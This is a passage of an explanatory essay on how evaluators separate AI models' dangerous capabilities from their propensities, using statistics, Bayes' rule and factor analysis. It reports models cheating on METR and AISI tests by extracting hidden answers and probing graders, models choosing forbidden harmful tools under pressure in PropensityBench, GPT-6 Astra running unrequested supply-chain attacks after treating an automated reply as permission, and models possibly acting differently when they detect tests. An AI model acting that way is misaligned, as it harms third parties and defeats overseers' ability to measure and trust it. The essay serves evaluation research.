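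*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tries to define "reliably" precisely with two thresholds. A success rate below the lower threshold counts as negligible, and a model with a success rate above the higher one counts as capable. The lower threshold is about 2.3%, because if a model fails all 128 attempts, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 3/128. This threshold works well for comparing models at mathematics, but it is too high to count as negligible for a dangerous task that someone can attempt thousands of times. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern.

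### What each observation shows

Applying the distinction to the things an evaluator commonly sees gives the following:

| Observation | What it shows about capability | What it shows about propensity |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Little, because it made no attempt | It tends to decline requests like this one |
| The model attempts the task and fails | Some evidence against the capability under those conditions | It will attempt the task on request |
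| The model succeeds on request | It has the capability under those conditions, unless memory or a shortcut explains the success | It complies with such requests, but it might never do this without one |
| The model does something harmful that nobody requested | It can do at least what it did in that setting | It has some tendency to act this way, at an unknown rate |
| The model behaves well | It may still be able to do harm | It behaved well there, and may not elsewhere |

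Anthropic requested the Firefox exploits, so they belong in the third row. If the model had written them when asked only for patches, they would show the same capability, but the evaluator would also have learned that the model sometimes attacks without a malicious user.

A long record of good behaviour can reassure a developer about the settings in which the model has worked, but it is much less reassuring once the model gets new tools, more freedom or a task it can't finish by permitted means.

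### A model that refuses 95 requests out of 100

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 different exercises in exploiting flaws in practice programs. The model refuses 95 and attempts five, and four of the attempts work. The evaluator could report either of two success rates:

- Raw rate: 4/100 = 4%
- Rate given an attempt: 4/5 = 80%

The raw rate describes what a person would get by sending each request once. It matters for misuse, and even a low rate isn't necessarily reassuring. If every try had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But the raw rate is a poor measure of the model's skill, because almost all the failures are refusals.

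The 80% is closer to a measure of capability, but five attempts are very few. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which behaves better with small samples than the usual textbook formula. With success rate p, number of attempts n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 5, this gives a range of about 38% to 96% for how often the model might succeed at such exercises when it attempts them.

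Even that interval assumes that the five attempted exercises are a random sample of the 100, and they may well be the easier ones. The model might attempt a short exercise with an obvious flaw because it looks like homework, but refuse a long one involving a real product because it looks like an attack. Suppose 20 exercises are easy and 80 are hard, and the model would succeed at 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones if it attempted them all. It would then solve 16 easy exercises and 8 hard ones, or 24% of the total, but an evaluator who saw only attempts at easy exercises would estimate 80%.

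The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if the model refuses simple requests because they are blunt and attempts difficult ones because they resemble professional work. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the 95 refused exercises, the model might have solved none or all of them, so its success rate had it attempted the whole set could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

More requests of the same kind would narrow the Wilson interval but not solve this problem, because the model would probably keep refusing the same sorts of exercise. The evaluator needs attempts at the refused exercises, and could get them by asking the developer for a version of the model without its usual restrictions. Elicitation experiments can also produce attempts that ordinary requests don't.

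### Successes that come from cheating

Refusals can make a capable model look weak, while cheating can make a model look more capable than it is at the task the evaluator cares about. Cheating left METR (2026) unable to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June.

METR wanted to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would score its work. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software.

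The time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so a few runs on those tasks can change the estimate a lot.

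Each row depends on a guess about what Sol would have done if it had kept to the rules. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. A model might cheat because it is stuck, or because cheating is quicker than solving a problem it is able to solve.

Discarding the misleading runs follows Harding and Sharadin's protocol, since a model that looks up the answer isn't attempting the task the evaluator set. But discarding them left METR without any data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the protocol can't replace that data.

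METR relied instead on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. The measured time horizon could therefore change with the instructions even if the model's skill stayed the same.

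The same cheating would be direct evidence if the target task were computer intrusion, because part of what an intruder does is get a system to reveal information its designers meant to hide. An evaluator interested in intrusion should keep those runs and record what they show, even though they spoil the measurement of ordinary programming.

Sol isn't unusual in cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on exercises that involve finding a hidden string in a simulated computer system, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. If an evaluator counted every cheating run as a success instead of a failure, GPT-5.4's success rate would rise by at most 14.1 percentage points. That difference may be tolerable in an average over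 many exercises, but not if the model cheats mainly on the few hard exercises that distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### Testing what a model chooses when it has the means

An evaluator can measure propensity by making the harmful act easy and seeing whether the model chooses it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated tools, so that even a model with no skill in biology, for example, could choose to misuse it.

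They wrote 979 scenarios about computer security, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources. They paired each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as lack of time or money, to make 5,874 tasks. In every task, the model has a workplace role and a job to finish. It gets a safe tool and a forbidden one, is told that both would achieve the same result, and is clearly warned about the harm the forbidden tool would do.

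The safe tool never works. Each correct use produces an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, not to how the model used it. The model can keep trying, stop, or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile it receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages from increasingly senior people. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

The main result is a score for how much a model tends to choose the forbidden tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest. The tools' names strongly affected some models' scores. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same.

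Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.0% measures what the model chose in a situation designed to make the harmful choice tempting. The safe tool always failed, the forbidden one always worked, and the model received a dozen messages demanding results. Few jobs combine all three conditions, so the score doesn't mean that the model would misuse its tools in 79% of ordinary jobs. The forbidden tool was also simpler to use because it needed no inputs, while the safe one required the model to gather information first. The score also doesn't show that the model could do the harmful thing without the forbidden tool.

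Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the absolute scores, since every model faces the same artificial situation. The change in o4-mini's score is especially informative because only the names differed. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that some models respond more to alarming words than to consequences. o4-mini may instead not have taken in the descriptions properly, which would be partly a failure of understanding. Because the benchmark's design rests on the assumption that a model understands its tools, its scores can't be used to distinguish carelessness from willingness to do harm.

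Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability had little connection with its score. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a strong result on ordinary tests whether a model will behave well or badly.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI tested for something closer to a real attack. It put OpenAI models through simulated security exercises and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which was outside the agreed scope. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people go on to use. The results, published in September 2026, showed that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

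The rates apply to simulated targets and to AISI's test conditions. For Astra, AISI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate safeguards meant to block this kind of activity, so the system it tested differed from the normal product customers use. AISI also drew on information from earlier incidents, so its scenarios were probably more likely than everyday work to bring out such behaviour.

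The 29.2% reflects both propensity and skill, because a model has to start an attack and also be good enough to complete it. Astra appears to be a much better attacker than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI exercise on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol succeeded in none.

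Suppose, for illustration, that both models began an unrequested attack in 30% of runs. If Astra completed 97% of the attacks it began and Sol completed 21%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, almost exactly what AISI found. The gap in completed attacks could therefore exist even if both models try equally often.

Some evidence counts against that extreme reading. AISI also reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, including steps short of a completed attack. Those steps also require some skill, but probably less than a completed attack does. The clearest comparison would count how often each model began an attack, whether or not the attack made any progress.

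What the instructions allowed also matters. After AISI rewrote them to say that only certain listed parts of the local environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Confusion about the limits of the exercise might explain some attacks under the original wording, but it is a much weaker explanation for the later ones.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks, so the attack rate may partly reflect the lack of an answer from a person.

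The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. A model might behave better if it recognises a test, or attack more freely if it recognises that nobody will get hurt. AISI says only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI found that agents in another evaluation did act against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

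OpenAI's own evaluations rank the two models the other way round, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can break fewer rules in general and still carry out more attacks of one serious kind. But neither ranking is enough to say simply that one model has the safer disposition, and an evaluator worried about supply-chain attacks should give more weight to the test that measured them.

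### Whether capability and propensity can be separated

A critic could object that capability and propensity are too entangled to measure separately. To complete a long task such as breaking into a network, a model has to keep going after failures, check its work and notice when a plan isn't working. If it gives up after ten minutes, one evaluator may say that it can't do the task, and another that it can but tends to give up. Discarding refusals doesn't show which evaluator is right, because the model did attempt the task.

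A harder case for Harding and Sharadin's own account would be a model trained so thoroughly that it never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and under their definition it would then have the capability. Yet most people would say that the training had removed the capability.

One way to repair the definition of capability is to require that the model could get to the result through an action practically available to it. But Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability by how likely the model is to take it. That likelihood is a propensity, so the repaired definition depends on propensity after all.

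Evaluators can answer that they only need to fix and state the conditions for each measurement, not draw a perfect boundary between capability and propensity. To measure capability, they might remove the restrictions, use the best prompt they found, allow 20 hours of work and report how many attempts succeeded. To measure propensity, they might leave the restrictions on, give ordinary instructions and report how many runs included an attack that nobody had requested. If the model still tends to give up despite prompts to continue, that tendency counts as part of the capability result, and readers can see how hard the evaluators tried to overcome it.

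The same approach works for a model that never attempts the task. If outsiders can download the model and retrain it, the evaluator should find out what it can do after some retraining. If it will stay on the developer's servers, behind effective controls, the evaluator should find out whether any prompt available to users gets it to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin themselves distinguish a model's general capability from what it can do in a particular deployment.

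This answer is good enough for most testing, because an evaluator has to choose some conditions anyway, but the choice then matters a great deal. Evaluators can learn little about a stolen model from results obtained with the safeguards on, or about a model under pressure to finish from results obtained in calm office work. If a model recognises tests and holds back in all of them, both measurements will be too low, however carefully the evaluators describe the conditions.

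How evaluators should compare models also depends on whether they are measuring capability or propensity. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of capability should let each model work under the conditions that suit it best, even if this means using different prompts. To compare propensities, evaluators should keep the circumstances the same, because a change in pressure or wording can affect behaviour as much as a change of model.

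## How much a success in one setting shows about another

Suppose a model has completed a safe task, and an evaluator has ruled out memory and cheating as explanations. How much the success shows about the target task depends on what the two tasks have in common. Evaluators rely on three inferences.

The strongest inference is from a skill to the same skill used for another purpose. A model that finds an unknown flaw in Firefox for Mozilla could find the same flaw for a criminal, because the search is the same in both cases. The model might refuse to help the criminal, but refusing would reflect its propensity rather than its capability.

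It is riskier to infer the target capability from a component skill that both tasks share. For example, someone who inferred from Claude Opus 4.6's patches that it could also write exploits would have overrated the model.

The weakest inference is from general competence. A model that does well in mathematics, law and programming probably also knows a fair amount of virology, even if nobody has tested it on the subject.

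Even the strongest inference assumes that the model can still use the skill in the new setting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that might help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study's findings would hold outside the experiment, and no study received a high rating. The reviewers add that researchers may have no responsible way to produce a study that would earn one for the most dangerous properties. The low ratings don't show that the behaviour would disappear in real use, and the reviewers think the gap between experiments and real use may lead people to underestimate the risk. The review covers models from mid-2025 or earlier.

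### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule relates a test result to the probability that a model has the target capability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the target capability than if it lacks it. When a model passes a test,

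likelihood ratio = P(pass | capable) / P(pass | not capable)

Suppose the target task is taking over a fully protected browser, and before any test an evaluator puts the probability that a new model can do it at 10%. The evaluator also believes that 90% of models that can do the task can write a good patch, and that 30% of models that can't do it can too. If the new model writes a good patch, the likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds that it can do the task rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%.

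A closer proxy is exploiting a flaw in a browser running without its sandbox. Suppose 80% of capable models pass this test and only 5% of the others do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9 and the probability from 10% to 64%.

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 are capable.

| Result | Capable models with this result | Other models with this result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is capable |
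|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a good patch | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 3 | 25% |
| Exploits a browser without a sandbox | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 16 | 64% |
| Does both, if the tests are independent | 72 of 100 | 13.5 of 900 | 48 | 84% |
| Does both, if every model that writes the exploit can also write the patch | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 16 | 64% |

Passing the exploit test is much stronger evidence than passing the patch test. Fewer capable models pass the exploit test, but very few incapable models pass it. If half of capable models and 1% of the others pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 50. If every capable model passes but half of the others do too, the ratio is only 2. An evaluator judging a success should therefore ask how a model could have passed without being able to do the target task.

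Success on a proxy task is stronger evidence of a dangerous capability when a model without that capability would be unlikely to succeed. If the proxy uses the same skill as the target task, a model has few ways to pass it without having the target capability. If the two tasks share only a component, any model that has the component will pass, even if it lacks the other skills the target task requires. General competence is weaker evidence still, because many models do well on ordinary tests and few of them may have the dangerous capability.

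The result depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If 2% of incapable models pass the exploit test instead of 5%, a success raises the probability that the model is capable from 10% to 82%. If 15% of them pass, it rises only to 37%. The starting probability also matters. With the 5% pass rate, the likelihood ratio is 16, which raises a starting probability of 1% to 14% and one of 50% to 94%. Two evaluators who agree about the test can therefore still disagree about how likely the model is to be capable.

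Evaluators can't directly measure the rate at which incapable models pass, because they don't know which models have the target capability. They can estimate it from a difficult task that is safe to run, or ask experts for a range. Even with rough numbers, the calculation is useful because it makes people state their assumptions.

### Two successes that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the two tests gives a combined ratio of 3 × 16 = 48 and a probability of 84%. This is correct only if the test results are independent among capable models and also among incapable ones. Among incapable models, for instance, those that write the exploit must be no more likely than the rest to write a good patch.

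In practice, incapable models that write the exploit are probably more likely than other incapable models to write the patch too. A model that can't take over a protected browser may still be good at debugging, which would help it pass both tests. Suppose 60% of the incapable models that write the exploit can also write the patch, compared with 30% of all incapable models, and that the figure for capable models is 95%. Then 76 of the 100 capable models and 27 of the other 900 pass both tests, so the probability that a model passing both is capable is 74%.

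The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which any model that can write the exploit can also write the patch. An evaluator who has already seen the model write the exploit learns nothing more from seeing it write the patch, so the probability stays at 64%. Likewise, ten successes on similar patching exercises may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

An evaluator can avoid double-counting related successes by taking the results in order. After the first success, the evaluator estimates how much more likely a capable model is to pass the second test than an incapable model *that also passed the first*. The second test adds the most evidence when it checks something the first did not, such as whether the model can escape the sandbox in a browser attack.

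### Adding up the parts

It is tempting to test each part of a dangerous task separately and conclude from a row of high scores that the model can do the whole. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If it has to get all ten right in a row, and the failures are independent, its chance of completing the task is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With 20 steps, the chance is 12%. But if the model notices every error and can retry each step once, with the same chance of success as before, a step fails only when both attempts fail. This happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the chance of completing all ten steps becomes

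0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

The model's skill at each step is the same in both calculations. The large difference comes from its ability to notice mistakes and the time it has to correct them, and separate tests don't usually measure either. If the model notices only half of its errors, its chance of completing the task is about 57%.

Retrying a failed step is likely to help if the model made a random slip, but if it doesn't know something it needs, it will probably make the same mistake again. The setting also limits retries. A programmer learns within seconds that a program has crashed, whereas someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a step failed. An intruder's first mistake may set off an alarm and end the attempt.

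The assumption that failures are independent could also be wrong. If the model fails all ten steps on the same 10% of attempts, perhaps because it misunderstood the goal, it will complete the task on the other 90%. If it fails each step on a different 10% of attempts, it will never complete the task. Without retries, a 90% success rate on each of the ten steps is compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 90%, so the evaluator needs to test some of the steps together.

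Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe the reverse mistake. A model may often fail an exercise that contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten answers are right. It would be wrong to conclude that the model is bad at addition, because the arithmetic is no harder and there are just more chances to slip. They call this grouping *amalgamation*. It distorts a measurement of arithmetic skill, but a dangerous task with ten necessary steps does have ten chances to go wrong, so an evaluator who wants to know about the whole task should keep the steps together.

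### Evidence that abilities go together

General competence is evidence that a model can do a dangerous task only if a model's score in one field helps predict its score in another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared many models' scores on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

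One can turn these correlations into probabilities with some simplifying assumptions. Suppose only the top tenth of models have the target capability, scores follow a bell curve, and a new model ranks in the top fifth on a benchmark from another category. With a rank correlation of 0.68, the probability that the model has the capability rises from 10% to about 34%. With a correlation of 0.79, it rises to about 40%. A good result in a distant field is nearly as strong evidence as a good result on a typical benchmark in the same category, but it leaves the evaluator far from certain.

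Factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence, looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between models' scores on different tests. Principal component analysis is a closely related technique. If one quantity accounts for most of the variation in scores, models differ mainly in how good they are overall.

Most of the analyses have found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, according to a review of their study in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *AGC-Bench* (2026) used newer data, the first from ordinary benchmarks and the second from tests of creative work. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) studied how the factor changed as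 developers released new models.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the methods and numbers of tests differ. All are higher than the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical of people.

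Other researchers have found more than one factor behind models' test scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), so the number depends on which models and tests a study includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on the second tend to be good at tasks that require acting over many steps, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

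The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. Epoch AI uses a logistic curve to convert a model's index value into an expected score, and in simplified form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how steeply the curve of scores rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. An evaluator could use the curve to predict a new model's score on a biology test before running it. If the model did far worse than predicted, the evaluator would have reason to check whether it had refused questions or had a gap in its training.

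A model's score on a general capability index can't show how close the model is to a dangerous capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Similarly, a ten-point gain on the index may add much more to a model's usefulness for an attack from one starting score than from another.

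If abilities are correlated, evaluators can more reliably infer one from another, but they have less reason to treat two tests as independent. A model that is good overall will tend to pass both the patch test and the exploit test. An evaluator who has accounted for a model's high index value shouldn't count each good benchmark score as further evidence, because the index already includes those scores.

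### Comparing the demands of a task with a model's abilities

A general index gives each model a single number, so it can't show that a model is strong in one respect and weak in another. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues described an alternative called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which measures tasks and models on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it requires.

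The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads each test question and rates its demands on every scale from 0 to 5 or above, following written descriptions with examples of each level.
2. Researchers run the model under study on the questions and estimate, for each scale, the level of demand it can handle.
3. They compare the resulting ability profile with the demands of a new task.

If a task demands level 4 on a scale where the model reaches only level 2, the researchers predict that the model will fail, even if it is far above the required level on every other scale. The shortfall also gives them an explanation for the failure. A score of 80% on a mathematics test wouldn't explain it, because the score doesn't show which questions the model missed or how hard they were.

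Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks, with 16,108 questions. They trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings and each model's past results, then used it to estimate the chance of success on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. Its average calibration error on these was 0.022, so the predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by about 2 percentage points on average. A predictor they made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, had an error of 0.075.

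A predictor can be well calibrated without identifying which questions a model will get right. If models succeed on 60% of questions, a predictor that always gives a 60% chance of success has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't distinguish one question from another. The ADeLe predictor was only slightly better than the fine-tuned model at distinguishing successes from failures. So the results support its estimates of success rates for groups of tasks more than its predictions for single tasks.

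ADeLe is useful for dangerous tasks because experts can rate what a task demands without anyone carrying it out. But its scales come from question-answering tests, so they may leave out an ability that matters in a long attack or in laboratory work. Comparing the model's abilities with the task's demands would then miss a weakness in that ability. The predictor's accuracy on unseen benchmarks is also weaker evidence of how well it would predict success in a months-long project than of how well it would predict results on other benchmarks.

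The latest application of profiles to real work also shows how they can mislead. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. The employees rated how important each ability was, because rating the demands of every workplace task was impractical. The suitability score therefore shows how well a system does on the abilities that matter most, not whether it can meet the demands of a particular task.

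Prunty and colleagues point out that an average score across abilities doesn't show whether a system meets the minimum a task requires. Suppose a task requires level 3 on each of three equally important abilities, and a model has levels 5, 5 and 1. Its average is 3.7, but it will fail. A high average is useful for choosing where to try out an office assistant, but for a dangerous task the evaluator needs to know whether each necessary ability is high enough.

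### Correlation across models and ability within one model

All the factor analyses compare models with one another. They can show that models with good mathematics scores usually have good biology scores, but not that being good at mathematics makes a model good at biology.

A developer might train ten models of increasing size on the same text and find that their chemistry scores predict their Portuguese scores almost perfectly, because the larger models learned more of both. An eleventh model trained without any Portuguese text may be just as good at chemistry but know no Portuguese. The two scores were correlated in the first ten models because those models had all learned from the same text and differed only in size.

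Scores on different benchmarks can also rise together because developers release models that are better at nearly everything than the models of a few years ago. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between benchmarks whose results span many years. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the share of variation that the general factor accounted for fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the agreement between benchmarks therefore remains after accounting for release date.

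*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, accounted for only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Models also differ in the quantity and quality of their training data, and more or better data can raise many scores at once.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. The 2026 analyses of 83 and 156 models still found a dominant general factor.

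He finds further signs of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he removes the general factor, which are mostly negative and average −0.24. However, removing a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces this average to about −1/4, whether or not models give up one ability to gain another. The more informative result is that scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions still correlate positively, as do scores on school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

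Zhou and colleagues have clearer evidence that training can raise some abilities more than others. In the three model families they studied, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason at length improved quantitative and logical reasoning. An evaluator who sees a large gain in mathematics from this kind of training therefore shouldn't assume an equal gain in knowledge of pathogens.

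Some evidence, such as Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview came to write better exploits, supports a causal connection between general ability and dangerous skills. But exploit writing is a form of coding that requires a lot of reasoning, so this case is closer to two tasks sharing a skill than to success in one field predicting success in an unrelated one.

### Models that never read the dangerous material

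In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran much the same experiment as in the Portuguese example, but with biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. They trained one on the unfiltered collection, and for the others they first removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

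The strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. O'Brien and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of harmless questions about subjects close to biological weapons. The multiple-choice version shows the model four possible answers together, while the version without choices scores each answer separately and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

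| Test | Unfiltered model | Model with the strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.05% | 55.53% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Hazardous biology, without seeing the choices | 36.34% | 24.44% |

The filtered model's average score on general benchmarks was about half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered model's. On the hazardous questions, it did no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing when the answer choices were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, its lead over guessing was about two fifths smaller than the unfiltered model's. Other versions of the filter also reduced hazardous knowledge, and some of the resulting models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model on the general benchmarks.

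An evaluator who had seen only the general scores couldn't have told which model had the hazardous knowledge, because a score of about 56% was about equally likely from either one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). When O'Brien and colleagues later trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about hazardous biology, the models still had trouble learning much of what had been filtered out.

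The filtered models could still use such information when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Their skill at reading and extracting an answer carried over to hazardous biology because it is the same skill whatever the subject. They lacked the knowledge itself, which they could only have learned from the removed documents.

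To judge whether a model can do a dangerous task, an evaluator has to know whether the model would need to remember the necessary facts or could look them up. If the facts are easy to find and the model can search the web, a test of what it remembers will underestimate what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues note that people could then use the search tool themselves, so the model may add little. If the task depends on unwritten experience, or on scattered papers that a beginner wouldn't know to look for, a gap in the model's training could matter much more.

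The experiment has limits as evidence about leading models. The models were small, and even the unfiltered one got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right. The tests covered factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. A far more capable model might work out some missing facts from general biology, which a small one couldn't.

General competence is still useful evidence despite this experiment. O'Brien and colleagues had to deliberately remove hazardous material from the training data to separate the two kinds of score. When a model is trained on ordinary text, high general scores make hazardous knowledge more likely. The evaluator should ask the developer what it filtered out, but may not get a detailed answer. O'Brien and colleagues say that some leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content without specifying precisely what or how much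 they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

### Uneven abilities and contaminated tests

People base their expectations about which abilities go together on other people. A person who can solve university mathematics problems can do basic sums, so an examiner needn't check. But Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve very hard mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". Prunty and colleagues argue that an otherwise capable AI system may lack basic abilities that employers take for granted, such as seeing and acting reliably in a cluttered environment.

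A model's uneven abilities can lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate it. A model may write an expert laboratory protocol but fail to notice that the beginner following it has misread a label. It may also fail at something that looks easy but still be capable of a dangerous task that doesn't require it. An impressive success is better evidence about the parts of the target task that the model performed than about the parts that people would consider easier.

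A high score can show little ability if the test is *contaminated*, meaning that the model saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Prunty and colleagues give the example of tests of whether someone understands other people's beliefs. A model may have read so many versions of these puzzles that it recognises the pattern, so its score may be weak evidence of how it would handle a new situation.

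Multiple-choice tests have a related weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer in WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three language models the possible answers without the questions, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers removed 405 questions, or about 32%, because all three models could answer them this way, according to the download page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, one of the models in the study. Their unfiltered model got 73% of those questions right but only 43% of the rest.

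Contamination and shortcuts make a success weaker evidence of capability because they help incapable models pass. In the browser example, 80% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones passed the exploit test, so a pass raised the probability that a model was capable from 10% to 64%. Suppose someone publishes the solutions, later models are trained on them, and the share of incapable models that pass rises to 25%. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 3.2, and a pass now raises the probability from 10% to only 26%.

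If the published solutions also helped with the patch test, a model could pass both tests for the same reason, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would again exaggerate the evidence. A few new questions that require the skill in an unfamiliar form can be more informative than hundreds the model may have seen.

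## How the rarity of a skill among people changes what the evidence shows

Evaluators often describe a model's success by comparing it with people, such as by saying that it did as well as a graduate student or better than 99% of programmers. How strongly such a comparison suggests that the model can do the target task depends partly on how many people can do that task.

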